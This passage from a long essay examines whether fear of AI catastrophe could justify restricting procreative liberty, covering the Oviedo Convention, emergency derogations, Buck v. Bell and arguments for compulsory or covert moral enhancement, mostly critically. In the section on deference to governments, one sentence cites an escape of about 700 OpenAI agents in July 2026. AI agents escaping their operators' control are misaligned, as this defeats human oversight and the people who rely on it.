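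Labels would do much less for people with intellectual disabilities who feel that selection insults them. A ban for their sake could therefore pass the third step, and would then depend on the weighing. Suppose the insult is a moderate harm (2) and it is plausible (1/2) that a ban would prevent it. If the ban interferes only lightly with procreative liberty, because the couple can still have a child, the two sides tie and the legislature may decide. If the interference is moderate, the weight of the parents' right is 2 and the ban fails.

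A government might also ban selection because it fears that more intelligent people would speed up dangerous AI. That prediction is as untested as the claim that they would save humanity. Such a ban would burden parents far less than a forced pregnancy would burden Clara, so the government could justify it with weaker evidence, but it would still need some evidence.

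## Emergency powers in human rights law and the bans on germline modification

A judge who applies the proportionality test weighs a measure's benefits against the right it limits. Some treaty rules do not allow this weighing, including a ban on germline editing that binds 31 states. A government that wanted to use germline editing to prevent an AI catastrophe might hope to escape such rules by declaring an emergency. Human rights treaties allow states to derogate from many rights, which means formally and temporarily suspending some of their obligations in a public emergency.

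### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its treaty on medicine, the *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997), is known as the Oviedo Convention. Article 13 permits modifying the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants".

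Editing an embryo for intelligence fails both of Article 13's conditions. The first condition also rules out one of the gentler alternatives, gene treatments to make consenting adults more intelligent, even if their children could not inherit the change. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997), which is not binding, traces the article to a fear that someone will deliberately produce "individuals or entire groups endowed with particular characteristics and required qualities". That fear applies to a state programme to breed AI safety researchers, but not to parents who choose enhancement for their own reasons.

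The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) defines a preventive intervention as one that aims to avoid a disease or disorder recognised by accepted medical standards. Average intelligence is neither, so an advocate could not call such a programme "preventive" on the ground that it is meant to prevent extinction. The same document confirms that nobody may use edited embryos, eggs or sperm for procreation. Scientists may still edit them in the laboratory to study disease, with approval, although Article 18 forbids creating embryos for research.

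Article 26 lets states restrict many of the Convention's rights by law when necessary in a democratic society for public safety, public health, the prevention of crime or the rights of others. Preventing an AI catastrophe would serve public safety. But under Article 26's second paragraph, these restrictions "may not be placed on" eight listed articles, including Article 13. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters also left national security off the list of grounds and ruled out war as a ground for exceptions.

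Article 5, which requires free and informed consent to medical interventions, is not among the eight. On paper, a state could therefore find it easier to justify treating a woman against her will than letting a willing couple edit an embryo. The report gives only narrow examples of overriding consent, such as isolating a patient with a serious infectious disease, and other treaties also protect the woman. Still, this is a strange order of priority if the purpose of rights is to protect individuals. The drafters' explanation is that misusing genetics could endanger the human species. They had therefore already counted the survival of the species, which advocates of enhancement appeal to, as a reason for the ban in Article 13.

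### Which states are bound

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 31 states that had ratified the Convention by 14 November 2025. The largest are Turkey, France and Spain. Italy, Poland, the Netherlands and three others have signed but not ratified, so Article 13 does not bind them. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed, nor did the United States, Canada or Japan, which took part in the drafting and could have joined. Russia and China are not parties either.

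Staying outside the Convention does not make editing legal. Several of these countries have bans of their own:

| Country | National law on editing that descendants could inherit |
|---|---|
| Germany | A crime under the Embryo Protection Act of 1990, with up to five years in prison |
| United Kingdom | Clinics may not implant an embryo whose DNA someone has altered, apart from an exception for mitochondrial disease |
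| Canada | A crime since 2004, with up to ten years in prison |
| China | Implanting an edited embryo has been a crime since 2021, with up to seven years in prison |
| United States | Congress bars the drug regulator from considering any application for a trial |

A national legislature can repeal any of these laws without asking other countries. The American rule is the most fragile, because Congress first attached it to the federal budget in 2015 and it lapses unless Congress renews it.

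### Does any of this reach embryo selection?

Article 13 does not cover embryo selection, because choosing among embryos does not modify them. Critics of selection might instead cite Article 12, which allows tests that predict genetic disease only for health purposes or health research, and only with genetic counselling. An intelligence score is not such a test, because it does not predict disease. According to the explanatory report, Article 12 does not limit testing embryos for traits that will lead to serious disease. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine*, which covers genetic testing for health purposes, excludes tests on embryos and fetuses. In *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine of the Council of Europe*, DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, also finds no explicit rule on testing embryos before implantation.

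Article 14 forbids using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-linked disease. The drafters evidently knew how to ban selection for a particular trait, and they banned it only for sex. This counts against the possible reply that the report's remark covers only serious disease and that the drafters wanted to confine genetic prediction to health.

National law can be stricter than the Convention. British clinics may test embryos only for a short list of purposes, chiefly to avoid serious inherited conditions, so they cannot offer intelligence scores. The United States has no such rule. The Convention's firmest prohibition therefore applies to germline modification, which cannot yet raise anyone's intelligence. Scoring embryos for intelligence is already on sale, and its legality depends on national law.

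### How a state suspends rights

Two treaties set the main rules on derogation. The European Convention on Human Rights binds all 46 members of the Council of Europe and has its own court in Strasbourg. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a United Nations treaty whose parties include the United States.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists three conditions for a valid derogation:

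1. There is a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation".
2. The measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
3. They are consistent with the state's other obligations under international law.

Article 4 of the Covenant sets similar conditions. It also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race or sex. A state that compelled only women to take part in a programme would first have to show that it was not discriminating solely on the ground of sex.

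The third condition is decisive for states that have ratified the Oviedo Convention. A derogation from one treaty leaves a state's duties under other treaties in force. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) confirms that a state may not use the Covenant's emergency clause to breach another treaty. If France suspended parts of the European Convention on Human Rights, Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention would still bind it, and the Oviedo Convention has no derogation clause of its own.

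International law has a general defence of necessity, under which a state may break an obligation if nothing else can protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But a state cannot use this defence if the treaty it is breaking excludes it. The Oviedo Convention arguably excludes it, since its drafters would not make an exception even for war.

A government outside the Oviedo Convention can legalise voluntary editing by changing its own law, without an emergency. It would need an emergency only for measures that infringe other rights, such as heavy pressure on couples to have selected or edited children.

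### Is a forecast catastrophe an emergency?

In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), its first judgment on the merits of a case, the European Court of Human Rights defined a public emergency as "an exceptional situation of crisis or emergency which affects the whole population" and threatens the organised life of the community. The case concerned a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army whom Ireland had detained without trial. A catastrophe that killed everyone would meet this definition more fully than any terrorist campaign.

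In the Greek case of 1969, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, considered emergency measures by the military officers who had seized power two years earlier. The Commission required the emergency to be actual or imminent, and so exceptional that the ordinary restrictions the Convention allows would plainly be inadequate. It found that the evidence did not show such an emergency.

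The UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions*, non-binding guidelines that experts drafted in 1984, interpret the Covenant in much the same way. They require "exceptional and actual or imminent danger", as quoted by the Carter Center. The danger must affect the whole population and threaten its physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic institutions that protect rights. The Principles also rule out measures based only on apprehension of a potential danger.

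An AI catastrophe would be grave enough for emergency powers, but the requirement of imminence creates the same difficulty for enhancement as Walzer's test of supreme emergency, because a danger distant enough for enhanced children to help would not look like an emergency today. If a government expects the catastrophe in five years, a child conceived today would be too young to help, so nobody could call her conception strictly required. If it expects the catastrophe in 2065, she would have time to grow up, but parliament would also have time to change the law in the usual way.

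The best reply is again that the last chance to act is what matters, and this has some support in law. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court reviewed Britain's indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It accepted that the threat was imminent in 2001, although the London bombings came only in July 2005, and held that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. The International Court of Justice had gone further in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over Danube dams. It accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

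Neither ruling helps the argument from AI risk much. Terrorists could have attacked London on any day after the government acted, whereas the reply about the last chance concerns a disaster that is decades away. The Danube judgment does cover distant disasters, but only if they are certain to happen, and Hungary lost because the harm it feared was too uncertain. Forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 25%, so they have not shown that it is inevitable.

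The UN Human Rights Committee also insists that derogations be exceptional and temporary, and that their main aim be a return to normal. A programme of enhanced births could not produce results for more than twenty years. If it used germline editing, descendants would keep inheriting the changes after the government declared the emergency over.

### The case for deferring to governments

Advocates of emergency powers have a stronger argument in the courts' record, because judges rarely reject a government's claim that an emergency exists. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities a wide "margin of appreciation", meaning room for their own judgement, because they deal with a crisis directly and are in principle better placed to judge it than international judges. A crisis in one region can qualify as an emergency. The court has also never expressly required an emergency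 to be temporary, and it accepted derogations over terrorism in Northern Ireland in decisions from 1978 to 2001.

A government could argue that if bombings in one part of the United Kingdom threatened the life of the nation for decades, so does a technology that many researchers think might kill everyone. It could cite the surveys, the AI companies' own warnings, and the escape of about 700 OpenAI agents in July 2026. The cases governments have lost on this point were weaker. In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), for example, the government had declared an emergency during post-election protests but could not show that they threatened the nation's life. A court might well accept a declared AI emergency, especially if AI systems were already doing serious damage.

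Even if the Strasbourg court accepted that an emergency existed, the government would also have to show that each measure was strictly required. In *A and Others*, the court accepted that Britain faced an emergency but still ruled against it. Britain had detained foreign suspects while leaving British suspects free, which the court found disproportionate and discriminatory. Britain's highest court had already reached the same conclusion. In such cases, the Strasbourg court departs from the national court's ruling only if the national court misapplied the law or reached a manifestly unreasonable result.

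An AI emergency would much more readily justify shutting down a data centre or seizing a company's chips, since these measures target the danger directly and take effect immediately. The UN Human Rights Committee considers ordinary limits on rights such as freedom of movement generally sufficient even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. Under the UN ECOSOC principles, a derogation is not strictly required if such ordinary measures would be adequate, and the state bears the burden of justification.

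The European Court of Human Rights applies the test of strict necessity more stringently as an emergency becomes less intense. Yudkowsky and Soares propose halting AI development before enhancing people. A successful halt would reduce the immediate danger, and so make the test harder to satisfy just when enhancement could begin to matter.

A state that derogates must also give its reasons. The European Convention on Human Rights requires it to keep the Council of Europe's Secretary General fully informed of its measures and the reasons for them. The Covenant requires it to notify the other parties immediately through the UN Secretary-General, and the UN Human Rights Committee expects full information and a clear explanation. A government relying on the argument from AI risk would have to explain why it expected more births of enhanced children to reduce the danger, and no survey or experiment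 provides evidence that they would.

### Rights that no emergency can suspend

Both treaties forbid states to derogate from certain rights, even in an emergency. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, these include the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the bans on torture, inhuman treatment, slavery and punishment without law. The Covenant's list is longer and includes freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Covenant's ban on torture also forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their consent.

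The Covenant's rule against experimenting on people without their consent would limit even a government that had repealed its own ban on editing. Nobody has carried a pregnancy with an embryo edited for intelligence, so the first such pregnancies would be experiments. A state bound by the Covenant could not order a woman to take part, however great the danger from AI.

The rule is less clear about the child. She cannot consent before she exists, but no child consents to IVF either, and General Comment 29 does not discuss embryos. Once born, she would be a person, and researchers would want to examine her for decades, though she could refuse as an adult. The Covenant's text doesn't prohibit a willing couple from editing their embryo. Embryo selection is harder to describe as an experiment than editing is, because IVF is established.

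The table compares these rules with the relevant articles of the Oviedo Convention.

| Rule | Limits in ordinary times | Suspension in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for private and family life (European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8) | Allowed if necessary for a listed aim | Allowed if strictly required |
| No inhuman treatment (European Convention on Human Rights, Article 3) | None | None |
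| No medical experiments without consent (Covenant, Article 7) | None | None |
| Consent to medical interventions (Oviedo Convention, Article 5) | Allowed for public safety and three other aims | No separate power |
| No germline modification (Oviedo Convention, Article 13) | None | None |

The rules in the second and third rows resemble an absolutist's view of rights, since states agreed to keep them in any emergency. The last row differs in practice because a state can leave the Oviedo Convention.

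### Changing the law without an emergency

Under Article 37, a state may leave the Oviedo Convention at any time by notifying the Secretary General, and need not give a reason. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. If France gave notice on 10 January, Article 13 would cease to bind it on 1 May. But the Convention's rules on consent, medical research and the sale of body parts would also cease to bind France, and it would still have to change its own law before anyone could lawfully edit an embryo for a pregnancy.

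Amendment is slower but more selective. Any party can propose a change to Article 13. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee must adopt the text by a two-thirds majority, and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, must approve it. The amendment takes effect once five parties, including at least four Council of Europe members, have accepted it, and it binds only those that accept. A few states could therefore relax the ban for themselves if enough others agreed to let them.

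A state can also make a reservation, an exception for itself, but only when signing or ratifying the treaty, and only where its existing law conflicts with a particular article. Armenia made one to Article 14 because its law lets families with three children of one sex choose the sex of the next. Overheid.nl's *Convention for the protection of human rights and dignity*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists no withdrawals and no reservations to Article 13.

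The Convention's ban was most recently extended to Armenia, which ratified in October 2025 and has been bound by Article 13 since 1 February 2026. When the bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 between 2020 and 2022, it decided that the conditions for changing it were "not met", citing the state of the science and the ethical issues. Professional opinion has been moving the same way, and in May 2025 three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using heritable editing to create children.

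In 2015 the British Parliament loosened such a rule for one narrow purpose, preventing mitochondrial disease. It allowed clinics to combine the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. Doctors in Newcastle announced the first eight births in July 2025. Parliament did not declare an emergency, and it acted for families with a known disease after years of scientific review and public consultation.

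Advocates of enhancement would find that pace too slow. On Benson-Tilsen's rough guess, a ten-year delay would add about one percentage point of risk. A ten-year moratorium on pregnancies would probably delay enhancement by less than ten years, because laboratory research could continue. Advocates who accept the figure can present it to a parliament as a reason to reform the law sooner, and members who doubt it can vote against the reform.

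## Whether the same reasoning would permit coercion

A parliament that allows germline editing because of the danger from AI may later face the same argument for requiring it. Critics can use this possibility as a reductio ad absurdum, arguing that the reasoning must be wrong because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion.

### The reductio

1. If a given risk reduction justifies infringing one right, a larger risk reduction justifies infringing a weightier right.
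2. A compulsory enhancement programme would lower the risk of catastrophe more than a voluntary one.
3. So if the danger from AI justifies infringing lesser rights for the sake of enhancement, it also justifies compulsion.
4. Compulsory enhancement is wrong.
5. Therefore the danger from AI does not justify infringing even the lesser rights.

Premise 1 is too simple. If one right weighs 500 times as much as another, a risk reduction that is only 10% larger will not justify infringing the weightier right. The third step follows only if compulsion lowers the risk by enough to match the extra burden.

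Premise 2 is doubtful because nobody has shown that more enhanced children would make a catastrophe less likely. But advocates of enhancement cannot easily raise this objection. If they claim that a thousand gifted children would lower the risk, they can hardly deny that ten thousand would lower it further. If they reply that the effect of the larger programme is unknown, they must concede that the effect of the smaller one is unknown too.

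The reductio does not affect an advocate who only wants willing couples to be free to choose among their embryos. That choice infringes no right, so she does not need premise 1. This is largely Benson-Tilsen's position, since he wants a firewall between AI risk and parents' choices. The reductio applies to anyone who cites the size of the danger to excuse an infringement, such as editing embryos before the technique is safe, or paying bonuses that poor women cannot afford to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares do not propose compulsion, but they want the ethical issues weighed against everyone's death, which few objections could outweigh.

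### Compulsory moral enhancement

Some philosophers have argued openly from catastrophic risk to compulsion. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend moral enhancement, whether by drugs or by genetic changes, in roughly these steps:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Technology is giving more and more people, perhaps millions this century, the power to destroy life on Earth.
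3. In so large a population, a few people will be immoral enough to use that power.
4. Moral education alone is probably too weak to prevent this.
5. So we should develop biological means of moral enhancement and apply them.

They illustrate the first step with driving. Most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Their list of dangerous technologies includes AI as well as biological weapons.

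In their 2008 article, quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?*, they argued that if moral enhancement became safe, there would be strong reasons to make it "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. If it were voluntary, a single fanatic who refused it could still kill everyone.

The philosopher John Harris objects that this would destroy a valuable freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes his opposition to making immoral acts impossible when we could give people reasons not to commit them. Persson and Savulescu reply that we remain free whether or not prior causes fully determine our choices. If they do, enhancement only makes us choose well more often, as good people already do. If they don't, enhancement cannot fully control us. This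 may be right about an enhanced person's will, but it doesn't address her complaint that the state drugged her without her consent.

*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports a broader objection from Vojin Rakić. He thinks compulsory enhancement would deprive humanity of "a key element of our specifically human existence", and so would itself be a catastrophe of the kind it was meant to prevent. He would make it voluntary. The Prindle Institute's article adds that if most people volunteered, the rest might behave better too, because we learn our attitudes from those around us. That could reduce ordinary wrongdoing, but Persson and Savulescu are worried about the rare person who isn't influenced in this way.

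In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) imagine a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's mind and erases any decision to murder, torture or rape. It does not intervene in petty theft, because interfering with freedom is bad and is justified only if it prevents something worse. They doubt that anyone will build such a machine, and use it to test our intuitions. They also suggest that the right to privacy, which the machine seems to violate, may not exist. Their limit on interference therefore depends on comparing harms, and would easily permit a measure that prevented extinction.

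They want to compel everyone because those who refuse may be the dangerous ones. That reason doesn't apply to reproductive enhancement, since a woman who declines to have a gifted child endangers nobody. But an advocate of enhancement who weighs rights against extinction makes the same kind of comparison, and would need some other reason to reject compulsion.

### Doing it in secret

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield (2019) extends Persson and Savulescu's proposal, arguing that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, the state should give it to people without their knowledge. The state might add a drug to the water supply, or give it to children with their vaccines and leave it out of their medical records.

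Crutchfield reasons that preventing everyone's death is a matter of public health, so officials should compare programmes by the values of public health ethics. If people knew about the programme, some would evade it, which would make it less effective. The state would have to fine or imprison those who refused, which would restrict their liberty, and the rich could pay the fines. A secret programme would avoid these problems. Crutchfield concedes that it would do worse on transparency and perhaps on trust, but he thinks effectiveness, liberty, equality and fairness matter more.

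His measure of liberty is hard to accept, because it makes a state look less coercive when it leaves its citizens unable to object. Secrecy would also undermine the safety he assumes. If the drug harmed some children years later, their doctors could not trace the harm to something missing from their records. His measure of liberty would also favour a government that secretly had clinics implant the highest-scoring embryo over one that openly ordered women to accept it.

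Crutchfield argues for compulsion on the grounds that the harm from failing to prevent such a disaster is "indefinitely high", so no intervention that is necessary, safe and effective could be too great a burden. Later he says that a 50% chance of disaster seems enough to trigger the programme, while a 0.1% chance seems too little. These claims are hard to reconcile, since 0.1% of an indefinitely high harm is also indefinitely high. The forecasts for AI mostly fall between his two figures, so he offers no guidance to a government relying on those forecasts.

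In 2019, Crutchfield argued only that if moral enhancement is compulsory, it should also be covert. He admits that a reader who finds secrecy intolerable can instead conclude that compulsion is wrong. *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (Crutchfield 2021) goes further, arguing that moral enhancement should be both compulsory and covert.

Alexander Zambrano replied that a public health measure may restrict liberty to prevent harm only if the harm is specific, officials know how it would come about, and direct evidence shows that it is imminent or would be without the measure. In his answer, *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, Crutchfield grants for the sake of argument that secret moral enhancement fails all three conditions, but he rejects them as too strict because they would also rule out tobacco taxes, fluoridated water, and quarantine for a new disease when nobody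 yet understands how it spreads.

These examples show that Zambrano's conditions are too strict to apply to every restriction on liberty, but most of the examples involve light burdens. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ethical issues* ranks measures on an "intervention ladder" from least to most coercive, and requires a stronger justification at each higher step. A statistical association can justify a cigarette tax, while changing a child's character without her parents' knowledge could still require meeting all of Zambrano's conditions. Quarantine is a heavier burden than a tax, but in Crutchfield's example there is strong evidence that the patient's disease is infectious.

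Fluoride, which Persson and Savulescu also cite, is a poor precedent for secrecy. According to ethics advice published by the Government of Canada (2019), the best way to decide on fluoridation may be a democratic process with public education and consultation, and limiting people's choice is arguably justifiable if less coercive measures have failed.

### *Buck v. Bell*

In 1927 the US Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about reproduction when it upheld an order to sterilise Carrie Buck, with one judge dissenting. A Virginia law of 1924 let the heads of certain state institutions have inmates sterilised if they had a supposedly hereditary form of insanity or "imbecility". Officials chose Buck, who was eighteen, and called her, her mother and her baby daughter feeble-minded.

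Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, argued that because the state could demand the lives of its best citizens for the public welfare, it would be strange if it could not demand "lesser sacrifices" from people who, in his view, already weakened it. He also reasoned from a smaller imposition, compulsory vaccination, writing that the principle behind it was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

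Holmes's second inference stretched the precedent he cited, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). EPPC's *Judicial Precedents and Vaccine Mandates*, an article by a think tank critical of such mandates, points out that Jacobson faced only a fine, worth about $155 today, and that Holmes turned a limited ruling into a general principle. Vaccination also protects other people from an infection the unvaccinated person could pass on, whereas the "danger" Carrie Buck posed was that she might have children whom the state considered unfit.

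Holmes did not examine the evidence for sterilisation himself. He wrote that, given the legislature's declarations and the lower court's findings, the Supreme Court could not say that the grounds for sterilisation did not exist, and that if they existed, they justified the result. Virginia's law gave inmates notice, a hearing and several appeals, and Holmes praised this procedure. But these safeguards gave inmates little protection because the judges accepted the state's theory of heredity without testing it.

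Karst (1986), in *Buck v. Bell*, calls the decision's authority as a precedent doubtful and refers readers to *Skinner v. Oklahoma*. *Buck* is still uncomfortable for anyone who weighs reproductive rights against public dangers. Holmes wanted to prevent the country from "being swamped with incompetence", a far smaller threat than extinction. By the same reasoning, an official who could cite the survival of humanity would have a much stronger case for coercion.

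### Surveillance and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) applies similar reasoning to privacy. The hypothesis is that some possible inventions would devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at preventing it. One example is a weapon of mass destruction so easy to make that any angry individual could use it.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the remedy Bostrom considers, which combines constant surveillance, preventive policing and some form of effective world governance. Everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials would monitor the tags and could send police or drones to stop a suspect. An AI system would watch for misuse by the officials.

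Cremer and Kemp call this Bostrom's preferred solution, which goes further than the passages they quote. Those passages are conditional. In them, Bostrom describes what it would take to control such an invention and suggests that big changes in policing and governance "might be the only way" to stabilise civilisation, but he does not claim that such an invention exists or that governments should start issuing tags. However, he also says that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone made the invention. A government that believed this could not wait for proof of the danger, so the condition might do little to restrain it.

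More broadly, Cremer and Kemp argue that existential-risk reasoning provides a ready-made excuse for extreme measures. They cite the philosophers Peter Singer and Phil Torres, who warn that if humanity's long-term future outweighs everything else, almost any act can seem justified to someone who believes it improves our chances of survival. Cremer and Kemp say that others could exploit this reasoning, as Stalin exploited Marx, but they don't accuse most people who reason this way of wanting such acts.

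They support this with the history of emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to keep them under enormous secrecy. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's size and severity. That finding is suggestive, but governments may use more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the study did not measure.

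This history shows that fear of catastrophe can produce bad policy, but not that the underlying reasoning is invalid, since people can abuse a sound argument too. Still, a state deciding whether to adopt a principle has to consider how officials will use it, and they could use this one to justify opposite policies. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, note that Persson and Savulescu's fears give a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement while safe moral enhancement is a long way off. Governments could therefore cite the risk of extinction either to compel parents to select for intelligence or to forbid them from doing so.

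As a democratic safeguard, Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies that reduce existential risk. They think such a group would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's prospects. This is plausible when the voters might be among the billion, but less reassuring when a policy burdens only a few people. Virginia's elected legislature passed its sterilisation law, although the state excluded most Black citizens from voting and fell far short of the equal, deliberative democracy Cremer and Kemp have in mind. Even in a better democracy, a policy that forced some people to bear children would not burden most voters.

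### Can the reasoning stop before compulsion?

An advocate who accepts some rights infringements to reduce AI risk could argue that compulsion would backfire. Women might flee or hide their pregnancies, and children raised for a purpose might refuse to serve it. These predictions are reasonable, but they give only a practical reason against coercion, which disappears if a government finds a method that works. They can even be used to defend something worse. Crutchfield argues that the state should act in secret because people resist open compulsion.

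A sliding threshold looks more principled. In the earlier illustration, the threshold was two lives for a clinic that refuses Clara the embryo she prefers and 1,000 lives for a state that forces her to give birth. The table shows what each threshold permits if extinction would kill eight billion people.

| Claimed risk reduction from Clara's child | Lives saved on average | Refuse her preferred embryo? | Force her to give birth? |
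|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 billion | 1 | No | No |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |

The sliding threshold rules out compulsion on the middle row's estimate. But no evidence could distinguish that row from the one below it, so an official who wants to force Clara only has to make his estimate a thousand times more optimistic. Requiring more justification for graver infringements is principled, but whether that requirement rules out compulsion depends entirely on the estimate used.

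Gentler measures, such as safety research or a pause, are available, and this is a good objection to compulsion now. The objection depends less on precise estimates, but it would no longer apply if every gentler measure failed, so it leaves compulsion open as a last resort.

Defenders of the argument from AI risk can also object that the reductio proves too much. States justify quarantine during epidemics and conscription in wars by the size of the danger. If it were always wrong to accept heavier infringements for larger benefits, these policies would be wrong too. Most people accept at least some of them, so the reductio cannot show that rights never give way to public dangers.

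Quarantine offers little support for compulsory enhancement. It confines someone who may infect others, usually for days or weeks, and doctors understand how it works. Conscription is a closer comparison, because a conscript is not the source of the danger and the state uses him to protect everyone else, even though he may die. Holmes presumably had soldiers in mind when he wrote of calling on the best citizens for their lives. But states that conscript soldiers do not force healthy people to give up a kidney, although a transplant is far more likely to save a life than Clara's pregnancy is. People evidently see a difference between ordering someone to serve and taking over the inside of her body. That difference is a principled reason to treat forced pregnancy as a separate and graver kind of act. A threshold deontologist would still let the state force a pregnancy to prevent an otherwise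 certain extinction.

She would therefore reject premise 4 of the reductio if it means that compulsory enhancement would be wrong whatever it achieved. She can accept it as a claim about any programme a government could launch today, because nobody has shown that enhanced people would lower the risk at all. Read this way, the reductio refutes any version of the argument on which an untested estimate is sufficient because eight billion lives are at stake, since that would permit compulsion now. It doesn't refute a version that sets a fixed minimum of evidence for infringing a serious right. Describing a larger catastrophe or inventing a more optimistic number doesn't lower that minimum. Strong evidence would meet it, however, and a critic who thinks forced pregnancy would be wrong even then has to defend an absolute right.

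## The consequentialist case for treating reproductive rights as absolute

A critic can defend an absolute right against forced pregnancy without being an absolutist about morality. She might be a consequentialist, who judges everything by its results, and think that things will go better if no government ever forces anyone to bear a child or be sterilised. She would argue that people who believe they face an emergency are often wrong, and that overriding rights does lasting damage.

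Her rule would cover only compulsion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, an imaginary speaker makes the familiar argument that the evil was sterilising people against their will, not eugenics as such. Someone who disagrees about eugenics can still accept a rule against compulsion, and that rule leaves a couple free to choose among their ten embryos.

### Why consequentialists follow rules

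Few consequentialists think people should calculate the results of every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons. People often don't know what their options would lead to, and finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth. They also miscalculate, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. Finally, trust would break down if people stole whenever they convinced themselves that it did more good than harm, though some philosophers doubt this.

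LessWrong's *ethical injunction* adds that some opportunities to do good by breaking a rule exist only because people trust the rule. A man planning a murder will confess to a priest only if he expects the priest to keep quiet. If priests reported such confessions, nobody would make them. Similarly, a woman goes to a fertility clinic because she trusts the staff not to act against her wishes. If the state could override those wishes in an emergency, women would avoid clinics as soon as they heard that an emergency might be coming.

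The philosopher R. M. Hare built a general theory on such points. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who can work out the best act in any situation. A "prole", at the other extreme, cannot reason about morality and needs simple principles from other people. Hare thinks everyone is a mixture of the two. Under stress, people easily "cook" their reasoning, for example by persuading themselves that a convenient lie does hardly any harm. Hare therefore wants them to have firm principles for everyday use, and to choose those principles by thinking as much like the archangel as they can.

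Hare illustrates the choice with seat belts. Suppose wearing a belt lowers the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and raises it in 5%, such as when a car catches fire and an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear. A driver should still always wear one. Hare thinks philosophers who reject a moral principle because it gives the wrong answer in some bizarre case make a mistake like that of a driver who refuses to wear a belt for fear of fire.

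A consequentialist could say the same about a case in which only forced pregnancies can prevent extinction. But Hare also says we must weigh how good or bad the results are in each type of case, as well as how often it occurs. A burning car kills one driver, whereas extinction would kill everyone, so the exceptional case could matter even if it were extremely rare.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains how an inflexible rule can have better results than a flexible one. A principle's observance utility is the good that comes from people acting as it requires, and its acceptance utility is roughly the good that comes from people trying to follow it. A rule that permitted adultery only when a marriage was already breaking up might have a higher observance utility than a flat ban. But would-be adulterers are good at persuading themselves that a marriage is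 breaking up, so the ban may have a higher acceptance utility. Likewise, "never force a pregnancy unless nothing else can prevent extinction" would be a better rule than "never force a pregnancy" if officials applied it perfectly, but it might be worse if actual officials applied it.

Hare thinks that everyday principles can be overridden. The encyclopedia suggests that on his theory it could still be best for people to be unable even to consider certain acts in an emergency, such as executing an innocent man to prevent a lynching. But Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie saw a difficulty. An official who knows why she was taught that forced pregnancy is unthinkable also knows that it might be the best option in a real emergency, so she will think about it. Hare replied that a commander can keep both his tactics and the aim of victory in mind during a battle. That comparison suits a flexible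 rule better than an absolute one, because a good commander abandons a principle of war if following it would lose him the battle. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, adds that everyday rules conflict so often that people must use critical thinking very frequently.

A state can partly avoid this difficulty by passing a law against forced pregnancy and having judges enforce it, whatever a minister privately concludes. It then does not have to rely on what its officials find unthinkable.

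### Distrusting one's own good reasons

Yudkowsky, who now argues that enhanced people might save humanity from AI, made a case for inflexible rules in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He thinks people run on "corrupted hardware". For example, revolutionaries may sincerely believe that they would rule better than the current leaders, and then use power to benefit themselves, because evolution favoured ancestors who did so. Feeling that it would be right to seize power is therefore poor evidence that doing so would help anyone else.

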